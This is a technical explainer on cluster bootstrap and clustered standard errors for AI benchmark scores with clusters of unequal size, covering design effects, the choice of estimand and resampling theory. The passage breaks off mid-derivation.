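# Cluster bootstrap confidence intervals for AI benchmark scores with clusters of unequal size

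## Why does grouping change the error bar on a benchmark score?

An AI benchmark score is usually a model's average score over a set of questions or tasks. Other questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different average, so careful evaluators report an error bar with it. The usual error bar is calculated as if each answer were independent of the others. But benchmark questions often come in groups, such as a dozen questions about one passage or fifty variants of one problem. A model that misreads the passage tends to miss several of its questions at once, which makes the average vary more than the usual error bar allows for. One remedy, the cluster bootstrap, estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing whole groups at random. How well it works depends a good deal on how much the groups differ in size.

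### Standard errors, intervals and the bootstrap

An error bar depends on an assumption about what could have turned out differently. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The observed average score is then an estimate of μ, the average score the model would get over that whole population.

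Not every evaluator wants to estimate μ. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The second has a wider interval because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. When the questions are fixed, the only uncertainty comes from the model's randomness between runs. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, shows the difference on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond. Shared passages and problem families matter most when estimating accuracy on the wider universe.

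The standard error is the standard deviation of the average score across repeated studies, each with a fresh draw of questions. For N independent scores, an evaluator estimates it by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √N. A 95% confidence interval then runs from 1.96 standard errors below the average to 1.96 above. If many teams repeated the study, about 95% of their intervals should contain μ. The share that actually do is called the coverage, and researchers measure it in simulations, where they set μ themselves. Coverage can fall below 95% even when questions aren't grouped. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 independent right-or-wrong questions and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time.

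The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated resampling. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) describes a version in which the evaluator draws N scores at random from the N observed ones, with replacement, so some scores appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator averages this sample and repeats the process, say, 1,000 times. When the 1,000 averages are sorted from lowest to highest, the 25th and 975th are the ends of the percentile interval. The bootstrap is useful because the same method works for statistics with no simple standard error, such as the F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification accuracy.

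For a plain average of many scores, the ordinary bootstrap gives almost the same answer as the formula. Like the formula, it ignores grouping, because it redraws answers one at a time and so breaks up any groups. Anglin simulated a text classifier that was right more often for some authors than for others, with about three texts from each author. Ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true value only about 92% of the time, even after a correction for small samples.

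### Where the groups come from

The most obvious source of grouping is shared material. In reading-comprehension benchmarks such as DROP and SQuAD, several questions are about the same passage. The 11,873 development questions of SQuAD 2.0 belong to 1,204 paragraphs, which come from only 35 articles, so *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) warns against treating even the paragraphs as independent. Software benchmarks have the same structure. For example, SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories.

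It is less clear that questions should be grouped by subject. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, as clusters. That makes sense if a new edition of the benchmark might include other subjects. If every edition would keep the same 14 in the same proportions, the subjects add no sampling error. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, simulated both situations using MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that fall into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each simulated test took its problems from 12 of the 35 combinations, so that the mix changed from test to test, intervals that assume independence contained the true value 58% of the time. When the mix was fixed, they contained it 99% of the time.

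Prompt families arise when benchmark makers write a modest number of templates and generate many variants from each. GSM-Symbolic does this with grade-school math, changing the names and numbers in each problem but otherwise keeping it the same. A model that can solve one variant can usually solve the others.

Repeated runs are the last common source of grouping. A language model that samples its answers can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, so evaluators often run each question several times. Ten runs of 100 questions give 1,000 scores from only 100 questions, and Miller points out that a standard error that treats all 1,000 scores as independent is wrong however much data there is. From here on, "cluster" means a passage, a repository, a prompt family or a single question run several times.

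### The variance of a grouped average

A simple model shows how much clusters matter. Let there be D clusters, with n_i scores in cluster i and N scores in total, and write score j in cluster i as

y_ij = μ + u_i + e_ij

Here u_i is how much better or worse the AI model does on cluster i as a whole, and e_ij is the part specific to the individual score. The u_i and e_ij all have mean zero and are independent of one another, with variances σ_u² (between clusters) and σ_e² (within clusters). Statisticians call this a random-intercept model. It is the simplest linear mixed model, a regression that combines fixed quantities like μ with random effects like u_i. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) uses an extended form of it to compare several AI models on the same questions.

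The score on most leaderboards is the question-weighted mean, the sum of all scores divided by N. (An average of the cluster averages is a different quantity, with a different variance.) Since u_i enters the sum once for every score in its cluster, it carries a weight of n_i/N:

ȳ = μ + Σ (n_i/N) u_i + (1/N) Σ e_ij

The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by its squared weight. That gives

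Var(ȳ) = σ_u² · Σ n_i² / N² + σ_e² / N

Every added question shrinks the second term, but the first term shrinks only when there are more clusters or their sizes are more even. For example, doubling the number of questions in every cluster doubles each n_i and also N, which leaves the first term unchanged.

Several standard quantities follow from this formula. The intraclass correlation, ρ = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_e²), is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, and also the correlation between two scores from the same cluster. If all N scores were independent, the variance of the average would be (σ_u² + σ_e²)/N. The true variance divided by this naive one is the design effect:

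design effect = 1 + (Σ n_i² / N − 1) ρ

With equal clusters of m scores each, the design effect reduces to the textbook formula 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Dividing N by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent scores that would be just as informative. The effective number of clusters is N² / Σ n_i², which equals the actual number of clusters, D, when all clusters are the same size and is smaller than D otherwise. The between-cluster term is σ_u² divided by the effective number of clusters.

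This section and later ones use a small example with ten clusters of sizes 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 40, so N = 100. Let σ_u² = 0.04 and σ_e² = 0.16. The intraclass correlation is then 0.2, and the total variance is 0.20, the same as for right-or-wrong scores from a model that answers about 72% of questions correctly. The squared sizes sum to 2,376, so the effective number of clusters is 10,000/2,376, or 4.2. The naive 95% interval extends 0.088 either side of the average. The last column of the table gives its approximate coverage, assuming the average is normally distributed.

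| How the 100 scores arise | Variance of the average | Standard error | Design effect | Coverage of the naive interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.0020 | 0.045 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Ten clusters of ten | 0.0040 + 0.0016 = 0.0056 | 0.075 | 2.8 | 0.76 |
| Ten clusters of 1 to 40 | 0.0095 + 0.0016 = 0.0111 | 0.105 | 5.55 | 0.59 |

Grouping alone raises the standard error by two thirds, and unequal sizes raise it by another 40%. The cluster of 40 contributes 1,600 of the 2,376 in the sum of squared cluster sizes, so about two thirds of the between-cluster variance comes from the random draw for that one cluster. Doubling the size of every cluster would double the cost but lower the standard error only from 0.105 to 0.102.

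A common shortcut when cluster sizes differ is to put the average size into the textbook expression for the design effect. Anglin, following older advice from survey statistics, treats this as a reasonable approximation. In the example the average size is ten, so the shortcut gives a design effect of 2.8, about half the true value. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, a review from medical statistics, gives an expression that accounts for the spread in sizes: 1 + {(CV² + 1)n̄ − 1}ρ, where n̄ is the average cluster size and CV is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their average. In the example CV is 1.17, and this expression gives the correct 5.55. The shortcut causes little error when sizes vary by about a third around their average, but it badly underestimates the design effect when one cluster is much larger than the rest.

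### Miller's clustered standard error

An evaluator with real data does not know σ_u². Miller's paper brought to language-model evaluation a formula from the social sciences that does without it. In the notation used here,

SE_clustered = √[ SE_naive² + (1/N²) Σ_i Σ_j Σ_{k≠j} (y_ij − ȳ)(y_ik − ȳ) ]

The triple sum runs over all pairs of different scores within the same cluster. A pair increases the sum when both scores are on the same side of the overall average and decreases it when they are on opposite sides. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and the formula gives roughly the naive standard error. If scores within each cluster agree perfectly, each cluster counts as one observation. Mandujano Reyes connects the formula to the random-intercept model, in which each pair has covariance σ_u², so the extra term should be about σ_u² · Σ n_i(n_i − 1)/N². In the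 running example, this term is 0.0091, and adding it to the naive variance of 0.0020 gives the 0.0111 in the table. The formula has an advantage over the model when questions are much more redundant in some passages than in others, because it accounts for each cluster's own correlation, while the model uses a single σ_u² for all clusters.

Miller applied both formulas to answers from Anthropic models on three benchmarks. RACE-H is a reading-comprehension test like DROP. MGSM consists of math questions in several languages, and all the translations of a question form one cluster. Standard errors are in points on a 100-point scale.

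| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered standard error | Naive standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 1.34 | 0.44 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.62 | 0.86 | 1.88 |

These ratios fit the design effect fairly well. RACE-H has only three or four questions per passage, and the correction barely changes its error bar. MGSM has ten versions of each question, so its ratio implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.28. DROP averages 16 questions per passage, and its ratio would imply a correlation of about 0.54 if every passage had the same number of questions. If the number varies between passages, a weaker correlation would produce the same ratio, and the published numbers are not enough to tell which is the case.

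Miller saw little need for the bootstrap because the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent draws are approximately normal, already justifies the formula for any benchmark with many questions. Miller reserved resampling for complicated sampling schemes or estimators. When questions are grouped, though, the number of clusters must be large for the theorem to apply. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small clustered benchmarks and found that naive normal, clustered normal and ordinary bootstrap intervals all fell short of their stated coverage. Only intervals from a Bayesian model with a term for the clusters reached it. The comparison favoured that model because its prior assumptions matched the process that generated the data, but in further checks with mismatched priors, Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones.

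### How strong the correlation is in practice

Later measurements of the intraclass correlation range from almost zero to almost one, with prompt families among the highest. Qiu gave GSM-Symbolic problems to a small open mathematics model and estimated a correlation of 0.74 between variants of one template. Simulated tests of 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. The naive interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 0.99 to 0.51. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark with about 45 question variants per underlying rule, reports an average correlation of 0.90 across 30 models and a design effect of about 40. Accounting for this correlation raises the margin of error for a model at 75% accuracy from 1.2 points to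 7.5, enough to make three leading models indistinguishable. That calculation uses the average cluster size, so the true margin is wider if some rules have many more variants than others.

Repeated runs can be just as redundant. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge the same VerifyBench responses ten times each. The ten judgments provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and the prompt.

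Scores on items that share material, such as a paragraph or a code repository, are usually more weakly correlated, and sometimes whether a correlation appears at all depends on the type of score. *The Exceedance Design Effect* reports that on SQuAD 2.0, a model's continuous confidence that a question has no answer had a within-paragraph correlation indistinguishable from zero. Using a cut-off to turn this confidence into a yes-or-no result raised the correlation to 0.064. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu puts the correlation within repositories at about 0.037.

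Even a small correlation within clusters can widen the error bar considerably when the clusters are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which covers tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, calculates that a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9 with ten prompts per family and 3.4 with 25. In Qiu's SWE-bench data, taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of from the whole benchmark raised the standard deviation of the score by about a quarter.

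### What later work has adopted

Clustered standard errors are now a standard option in evaluation software. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) open-source evaluation framework, computes them when the user names a grouping variable. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, Inspect's default interval uses the t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters, which widens the interval when clusters are few, and users can choose a percentile cluster bootstrap instead. Inspect also averages repeated runs of a question into one score by default, as Miller advises. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that resamples whole clusters directly, and cites Miller's paper as the reason.

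Evaluation papers also use the cluster bootstrap, often for statistics more complicated than an average. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks language models by the research proposals they write, using 1,200 pairwise comparisons in groups of six that share a set of background literature. It ranks them with a Bradley–Terry model, which turns wins and losses into ability scores and has to be refitted on every resample. Resampling the 200 sets instead of the 1,200 comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27% and left the order of the models unchanged. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a test of defences against AI-written scams, resamples 20 scenario families with all their variants. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) resamples 29 base tasks in one analysis and 24 source tables in another. Twenty to thirty clusters is a small number, and the thousands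 of resamples these papers draw don't increase it.

Keller and colleagues fit mixed models to benchmark results, which gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions about the data. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) extends the clustered standard error formula from accuracy to F1 and similar metrics. Its proof requires independent clusters and a fixed upper limit on cluster size, so that no single cluster dominates as the data grow. The running example, with 40 of its 100 scores in one cluster, is far from meeting that condition, and clustered standard errors tend to be too small for such data.

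## Which average is the score: over questions or over clusters?

The cluster of 40 questions in the running example affects the score as well as its error bar. An average over all 100 questions gives that cluster 40% of the weight, while an average of the ten cluster averages gives it 10%. If the AI model does unusually badly on that cluster, the two averages differ, and a good interval for one can easily fail to contain the other. An evaluator therefore has to decide on the estimand, the quantity the interval should contain, before choosing a method.

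### Three averages and their weights

The question-weighted mean weights cluster i by n_i/N, and the cluster-weighted mean weights every cluster by 1/D. Fitting a linear mixed model produces a third average, the model's intercept. Around the true μ, the average of cluster i has variance σ_u² + σ_e²/n_i, and the mixed model weights each cluster by the inverse of this variance:

w_i ∝ 1/(σ_u² + σ_e²/n_i), or equivalently w_i ∝ n_i / (1 + (n_i − 1)ρ)

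When the intraclass correlation ρ is zero, each cluster's weight is proportional to its size, and the intercept equals the question-weighted mean. When ρ is one, all clusters have equal weight. In between, larger clusters have more weight, but less than in proportion to their size.

Suppose the AI model scores 0.40 on the cluster of 40 and 0.80 on every other cluster. The table uses the same variance components as the running example, σ_u² = 0.04 and σ_e² = 0.16.

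| Average | Weight of the 40-question cluster | Weight of each one-question cluster | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-weighted mean | 40% | 1% | 0.64 | 0.105 |
| Mixed-model intercept | 17% | 4% | 0.73 | 0.086 |
| Cluster-weighted mean | 10% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.100 |

The standard errors hold when cluster effects are unrelated to cluster size. All three averages then estimate the same μ, and the mixed model is the best choice because its weights give the smallest variance, which is the usual reason for fitting one. But the weights depend on the noise in the data rather than on which questions matter. If an evaluator halved σ_e² by averaging several runs of each question, the large cluster's weight would fall from 17% to 14% and the score would rise by about a point, even though the questions and the AI model were the same. This matters for the random effect block bootstrap,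 described later, because it starts from a fitted mixed model.

### Informative cluster size

The question-weighted and cluster-weighted means differ when performance is related to size. If μ_i is the AI model's expected score on cluster i, then across a population of clusters

question-weighted mean − cluster-weighted mean = Cov(n_i, μ_i) / E(n_i)

The right-hand side also equals the correlation between cluster size and cluster score, times the coefficient of variation of the sizes, times the standard deviation of the scores. So the difference is zero if the clusters are equal in size, if the AI model scores the same on all of them, or if size and score are uncorrelated. In the example, the difference is −0.12, larger in magnitude than any standard error in the table.

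Biostatisticians call cluster size informative when it is related to the outcome. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* (Seaman, Pavlou and Copas, 2014) gives two examples. Dental patients with fewer teeth tend to have worse teeth, and animals more sensitive to a toxin may have smaller litters with more deformed pups. In both cases, an average over teeth or pups suggests better health than an average over patients or litters. Under the formal definition, which the paper traces to Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg, size is uninformative if the expected outcome is the same whether every cluster or every member has equal weight. *An Examination of a Method for Marginal Inference* (Pavlou, Seaman and Copas, 2013) describes the choice as one between a typical member of a typical cluster and the population of all members.

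Hoffman and colleagues estimated the cluster-weighted quantity by drawing one member at random from each cluster, analysing that sample, and averaging the results over many draws. Williamson, Datta and Satten later obtained the same answer in large samples with less computation by weighting each observation by 1/n_i, where n_i is the size of its cluster. For a plain average, this weighting gives exactly the cluster-weighted mean.

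The mixed model does worse when cluster size is informative. Seaman and colleagues report a result by Neuhaus and McCulloch: under certain conditions, a model with a random intercept still estimates every coefficient correctly except the intercept. That may be harmless in a medical study, where researchers usually care about the effect of a treatment and not the baseline, but on a benchmark the intercept is the score.

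Cluster-randomised trials, in which researchers assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment, raise the same problem for treatment effects. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical trial with three clusters of 10 people, where the treatment effect is 5, and three clusters of 100, where it is 1. The average effect is 1.4 over people and 3 over clusters. Mixed models can be biased for both averages, and a larger sample does not remove the bias. Kahan and colleagues recommend an unweighted analysis of individuals with cluster-robust standard errors, or the same analysis with weights of 1/n_i to estimate the cluster average. For a single average, the unweighted analysis gives the question-weighted mean with Miller's clustered standard error, so Miller's method does not require cluster size to be unrelated to score.

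Kahan and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of informative cluster size. In the first, outcomes differ between small and large clusters but the treatment effect stays the same. In the second, the effect itself differs. For a difference in means, the two estimands diverge only in the second case. Similarly, if two AI models answer the same questions and both score ten points lower on large clusters, the gap between them is the same under either weighting. The choice of average affects the comparison only if the gap varies with cluster size.

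There is little evidence on how often this happens in trials. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed a trial of blood transfusion in six hospitals, with 91 to 201 patients each. For 5 of 17 outcomes, the patient and hospital averages differed by more than 10%. On a health rating scale, the estimated effect was 4.15 over patients, 2.84 over hospitals and 3.23 in a mixed model. All three intervals were wide and included zero, so with six hospitals the differences could easily be chance. *Use of estimands in cluster randomised trials*, a review of 73 trials, found that 37 used methods that assume uninformative cluster size and only three reported the size of every cluster, which readers would need to check that assumption.

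### Unequal subjects in MMLU

The choice of average can noticeably change a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 13,232 of its questions in 56 subjects. The median subject has 173 questions, and the smallest, college physics, has 91. The two largest, professional law with 1,534 and moral scenarios with 895, supply 18% of the questions but make up under 4% of the subjects.

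MMLU's two largest subjects, on law and morality, were also among the hardest for early models. Hendrycks and colleagues, who created the benchmark, reported near-random accuracy on both. If a model scores 20 points lower on these two subjects than on all the others, its question-weighted mean is about three points below its subject-weighted mean. For comparison, the naive 95% margin of error for a model at 70% accuracy is about 0.8 points. Larger subjects are not always harder, though. Abstract algebra, which has only about 100 questions, was also hard in the data of Xie and colleagues, which come mostly from small open models.

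A mixed model fitted to MMLU would come close to the subject-weighted mean, even if the evaluator had not chosen that mean. When every cluster is large, each cluster's average is already precise, so extra questions add little weight. Even with an intraclass correlation of only 0.05, professional law would get about 1.2 times the weight of college physics, although it has 17 times as many questions.

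Cluster sizes are partly an accident of how the benchmark was made. A table in *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) lists at least eight MMLU subjects with exactly 100 test questions, including business ethics and global facts. That number looks more like a minimum set by the benchmark's makers than a measure of each subject's importance. Filtering can also link size to difficulty. If benchmark makers discard questions that existing models answer correctly, hard passages keep more of their questions than easy ones.

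Which average to report depends on how the score will be used. Kahan and colleagues (2022) suggest averaging over patients when a hospital policy aims to reduce deaths, and consider an average over doctors when the aim is to change how doctors prescribe. The question-weighted mean suits a benchmark whose cluster sizes reflect how often users ask each kind of question. If the sizes only reflect how many questions were easy to collect, the cluster-weighted mean is easier to defend. GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older collections of language tasks, do roughly this by averaging over tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that equal task weights can also misrepresent what users experience, and suggests weighting by usage. Estimates of AI time horizons, the length of task an AI agent can complete, use a weighting between question and cluster weighting, giving each task from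 a large family less weight.

### Did anyone sample the clusters?

A question can belong to several groups at once. In MGSM, for example, Miller clusters by problem, but scores on questions in the same language are probably correlated too, so correlation alone is not enough to decide which grouping to use.

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022), which Miller cites for clustered standard errors, raises the same puzzle about economics, where researchers cluster by state but not by gender. It argues that the answer depends on how the researchers obtained the data. If a study draws only some clusters from a larger population, the standard error must allow for the clusters it missed. If it draws individuals at random from the whole population, an average needs no clustering correction, however correlated the outcomes within clusters are.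 Adding the correction anyway makes the interval too wide, sometimes by a large factor.

In an earlier version of the paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) showed this with a simulation. They created a population of ten million people in 100 equal clusters. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. They then drew 1% of the people at random, 10,000 times, and every sample included people from all 100 clusters. Ordinary 95% intervals contained zero 95.0% of the time. Clustered intervals were about seven times as wide and contained zero every time. If the 100 clusters had been a random draw from 1,000, the clustered intervals would have been correct. A single sample would look the same in both cases, so the researcher has to know how the sample was drawn.

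There are also cases in between. Suppose an evaluator draws D equal clusters at random from a population of M. The variance of the average is then approximately

Var(ȳ) = (1 − D/M) σ_u²/D + σ_e²/N

With ten clusters of ten questions each and the variances of the running example, the standard error is 0.075 if M is very large, 0.060 if M is 20, and 0.040 if M is 10, meaning that the sample includes every cluster. The usual clustered formula assumes that M is very large.

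This choice also determines how to resample a benchmark divided into subjects. The evaluator resamples whole subjects to generalise to new ones, or treats the subjects as strata to describe only those in the benchmark. Treating them as strata means keeping every subject in every resample and redrawing questions within each one. If questions share passages, the evaluator redraws whole passages within each subject. The same reasoning supports Miller's choice for MGSM if a new edition would have new problems in the same languages.

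Whether the clusters are treated as a sample or as the only subjects of interest can matter more than any refinement of the method. If the ten clusters in the running example are a sample of subjects, the standard error of the question-weighted mean is 0.105. If they are the only subjects of interest, it is 0.040, and the naive standard error of 0.045 is slightly too large, as in Qiu's simulation with a fixed mix of problems.

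Treating subjects as strata reduces the standard error of the cluster-weighted mean much less, from 0.100 to 0.077, because each of the two one-question subjects still has a tenth of the weight. Together they account for more than half of the remaining variance. A bootstrap within subjects would miss their contribution completely, because it would redraw the same question every time.

Abadie and colleagues give a second reason to cluster, which applies to experiments. If researchers assign a treatment to whole clusters, the standard error of its effect needs the clustering correction even when every cluster is in the data. For example, an evaluator comparing two prompt formats needs the correction if they use one format for all the questions about some passages and the other format for the remaining passages. Randomising the format separately for each question would avoid this need.

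Both the subjects and the questions can be treated as fixed. In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) considers this appropriate for reporting results on a published benchmark or for comparing two models on the same problems. Suppose a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Its score on this benchmark is 50% on every run, but its score on new problems remains uncertain. Ye cites Zhou and colleagues, who found that an interval pooling all repeated runs of coding problems was about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones. NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the questions in GPQA-Diamond but not on the wider population of similar questions.

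### A random sample of what?

Generalising to new questions or clusters assumes that the benchmark is roughly a random sample of them. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that it generally is not. They say that there is no single population of prompts for a benchmark to represent, because the relevant population depends on the user's application.

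Their evidence comes from four benchmarks, each with results from 8 to 14 models. They shuffled each model's results across prompts, which keeps the model's average but removes any pattern in which prompts it gets right. Prompts in the real data resembled one another more than prompts in the shuffled data. This is weaker evidence against random sampling than it may appear, because if some prompts are harder than others for every model, the test will find a pattern even when the prompts are drawn independently at random.

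In the study's preprint, the researchers grouped prompts by which models got them right, then recalculated the scores using only one representative per group or giving more weight to unusual prompts. Scores shifted by up to 10%, and some models moved by as many as five places in a ranking of 14. The shifts show how much a leaderboard can depend on the mix of prompts, although these weights are no more natural than equal ones.

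Miller's paper gives the usual defence of the assumption, though not in reply to this criticism. Miller calls the population of questions hypothetical and uses it to study the skill behind the score. On this view, nobody needs to have drawn the questions from a real list. The interval estimates how much the score would vary if the makers wrote another benchmark in the same way, which is useful when two models' scores differ by one point.

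The defence works only if the evaluator can say what "in the same way" means, including whether the new benchmark would have new passages, templates or subjects. Even then, it doesn't address the criticism about use. If a company mostly needs a model for contracts and law makes up 12% of the benchmark, a perfect interval for the benchmark's population can still be far from the performance the company will see. More questions of the same mix would only narrow the interval around an average that is wrong for the company. The company would need to reweight the subjects to match its own work and calculate the interval with the same weights.

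## How does resampling whole clusters work when their sizes differ?

An evaluator who regards the clusters as a sample from a larger population can imitate that sampling by redrawing whole clusters. This is the cluster bootstrap, and it has four steps:

1. Draw D clusters at random from the D in the benchmark, with replacement, giving every cluster the same chance at each draw.
2. Keep all the scores of each drawn cluster. If a cluster comes up twice, include all its scores twice.
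3. Recalculate the benchmark score from the resampled data.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the percentile interval of the recalculated scores.

Resampling whole clusters keeps scores from the same cluster together, so the resamples preserve their correlation. The evaluator only has to identify the clusters correctly, not estimate the correlation. In *Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler*, Loy and Korobova (2021) present software for five kinds of bootstrap and point out that resampling the data directly, as here, requires the weakest assumptions.

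The method needs the individual scores. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how narrow training can make a language model misbehave more generally, bases most of its intervals on 10,000 resamples of whole clusters. For some results the researchers had kept only the overall rate across 670 generated answers, so they used a standard interval for a proportion instead, with the number of prompts, 52, as the sample size.

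The third step depends on the choice of average. For the cluster-weighted mean, the evaluator averages the D drawn cluster averages, so the divisor is always D. For a mixed model's intercept, the evaluator refits the model to every resample and gives each copy of a repeated cluster its own label, because otherwise the software would merge the copies into one larger cluster. The question-weighted mean needs no refitting, but unequal cluster sizes complicate it.

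### A ratio of two random totals

Let t_i be the sum of the scores in cluster i, and K_i the number of times that cluster i comes up in a resample. The resampled question-weighted mean is

ȳ* = Σ K_i t_i / Σ K_i n_i

Both the numerator and the denominator of the score change from one resample to the next when clusters differ in size. If every cluster had ten questions, every resample of ten clusters would have 100 questions. In the running example, where clusters have 1 to 40 questions, a resample has 100 questions on average, with a standard deviation of √(Σ n_i² − N²/D) = √1,376, or about 37.

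Much of this variation comes from the cluster of 40. Each draw misses it with probability 0.9, so it is absent from 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of resamples. The table shows the effect for the AI model from the previous section, which scores 0.40 on that cluster, 0.80 on the others, and 0.64 overall.

| Times the cluster of 40 comes up | Share of resamples | Typical resampled score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0.80 |
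| 1 | 39% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.56 |
| 3 or more | 7% | 0.51 or lower |

More than a third of the resampled scores are exactly 0.80, so the 95% percentile interval ends there. It runs from about 0.48 to 0.80, while a normal interval with the clustered standard error runs from 0.43 to 0.85.

The two intervals differ in shape, but the standard errors behind them are almost the same. To see why, let r_i = n_i(ȳ_i − ȳ), where ȳ_i is the average score in cluster i. This is the amount by which the cluster's total exceeds what it would be if the AI model scored ȳ there. Then

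ȳ* − ȳ = Σ K_i r_i / N*

where N* is the number of questions in the resample. When no cluster is very large, N* stays close to N, and replacing one with the other changes little. Each draw then adds one of the r_i to the numerator, with equal probability. The r_i sum to zero, so a single draw has variance Σ r_i²/D, and D independent draws have variance Σ r_i². This gives

Var(ȳ*) ≈ Σ n_i² (ȳ_i − ȳ)² / N²

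Miller's clustered formula gives nearly the same result. For each cluster, the squared deviations in the naive part and the products in the triple sum add up to r_i². The only difference is whether the naive part divides by N or N − 1. In the example, both the formula and the bootstrap give a standard error of about 0.11.

The cluster bootstrap has little advantage over the formula for a plain average over many clusters, but it remains useful for other statistics. In *Bootstrap in Two-level models*, a note on the statistics program Mplus, Asparouhov and Muthén (2025) consider 100 resamples enough for a standard error in most cases. A percentile interval needs many more because its endpoints depend on the few most extreme resamples.

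The bootstrap and the formula also both tend to underestimate the variance, because they measure each cluster's deviation from an overall average that includes the cluster itself, which makes the deviation look smaller than it is. McCullagh (2000), in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, calculated that with D clusters of equal size, the bootstrap variance is (D − 1)/D times the true variance, so it is 10% too small with ten clusters. The shortfall is greater when one cluster is much larger than the rest. Under the random-intercept model, the approximation above gives the running example a standard error of about 0.083 on average, compared with the true 0.105.

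### Why the method works for unequal clusters

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), which tests AI models used as safety graders, includes a short proof that the cluster bootstrap is valid when there are many items. The proof treats all measurements on one item as a single vector. If the items are independent draws from one population, so are the vectors, and the standard theory for independent data applies however the measurements within an item are correlated.

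That proof covers vectors of fixed length. When passages have different numbers of questions, the same argument applies to the pair (t_i, n_i), where t_i is the total score of cluster i and n_i is its number of questions. The question-weighted mean is the average of t_i divided by the average of n_i, and the bootstrap works for smooth functions of averages. Since the evaluator redraws each cluster's size along with its score, the argument holds even if the AI model does worse on large clusters. It requires many clusters, none of which makes up a large part of the data.

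Proofs for mixed models start from a model of how the correlated scores arise. Field and Welsh (2007) considered two such models in *Bootstrapping clustered data*. The random-effect model has the same form as the random-intercept model used here. The transformation model produces correlated scores by applying a linear transformation to independent variables. The two models are the same if everything is normally distributed. Otherwise, estimates of means and variances have different distributions under the two models, as Field, Pang and Welsh (2008) showed in *Bootstrapping data with multiple levels of variation*.

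Field and Welsh proved that the cluster bootstrap gives consistent variance estimates under both models, meaning that the estimates approach the true variance as the data grow. For a bootstrap that resamples residuals, they proved this only under the transformation model. The difference matters for benchmarks because right-or-wrong scores are far from normal, and an evaluator can rarely tell which of the two models is closer to the truth.

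McCullagh had been much more pessimistic, concluding that resampling does not reliably estimate a variance unless the data are independent and identically distributed. The strongest evidence for this conclusion comes from crossed designs, such as a table in which every row and every column has its own effect, where McCullagh proved that no resampling scheme of the usual kind estimates the variance consistently. For separate clusters, however, McCullagh's own formulas support resampling them whole, since the factor (D − 1)/D approaches one as clusters are added.

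### Redrawing scores within the drawn clusters

In the two-stage bootstrap, also called the hierarchical bootstrap, the evaluator draws D clusters and then, from each drawn cluster, draws n_i of its scores with replacement. This seems closer to how a benchmark is built, since its makers choose passages and then write a few of the many possible questions about each. Loy and Korobova recommend it when researchers sampled both the clusters and their members.

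For an average, however, the second stage counts some of the noise twice. With ten clusters of ten and the usual variances (σ_u² = 0.04, σ_e² = 0.16), the average score in a cluster has variance

σ_u² + σ_e²/10 = 0.040 + 0.016 = 0.056

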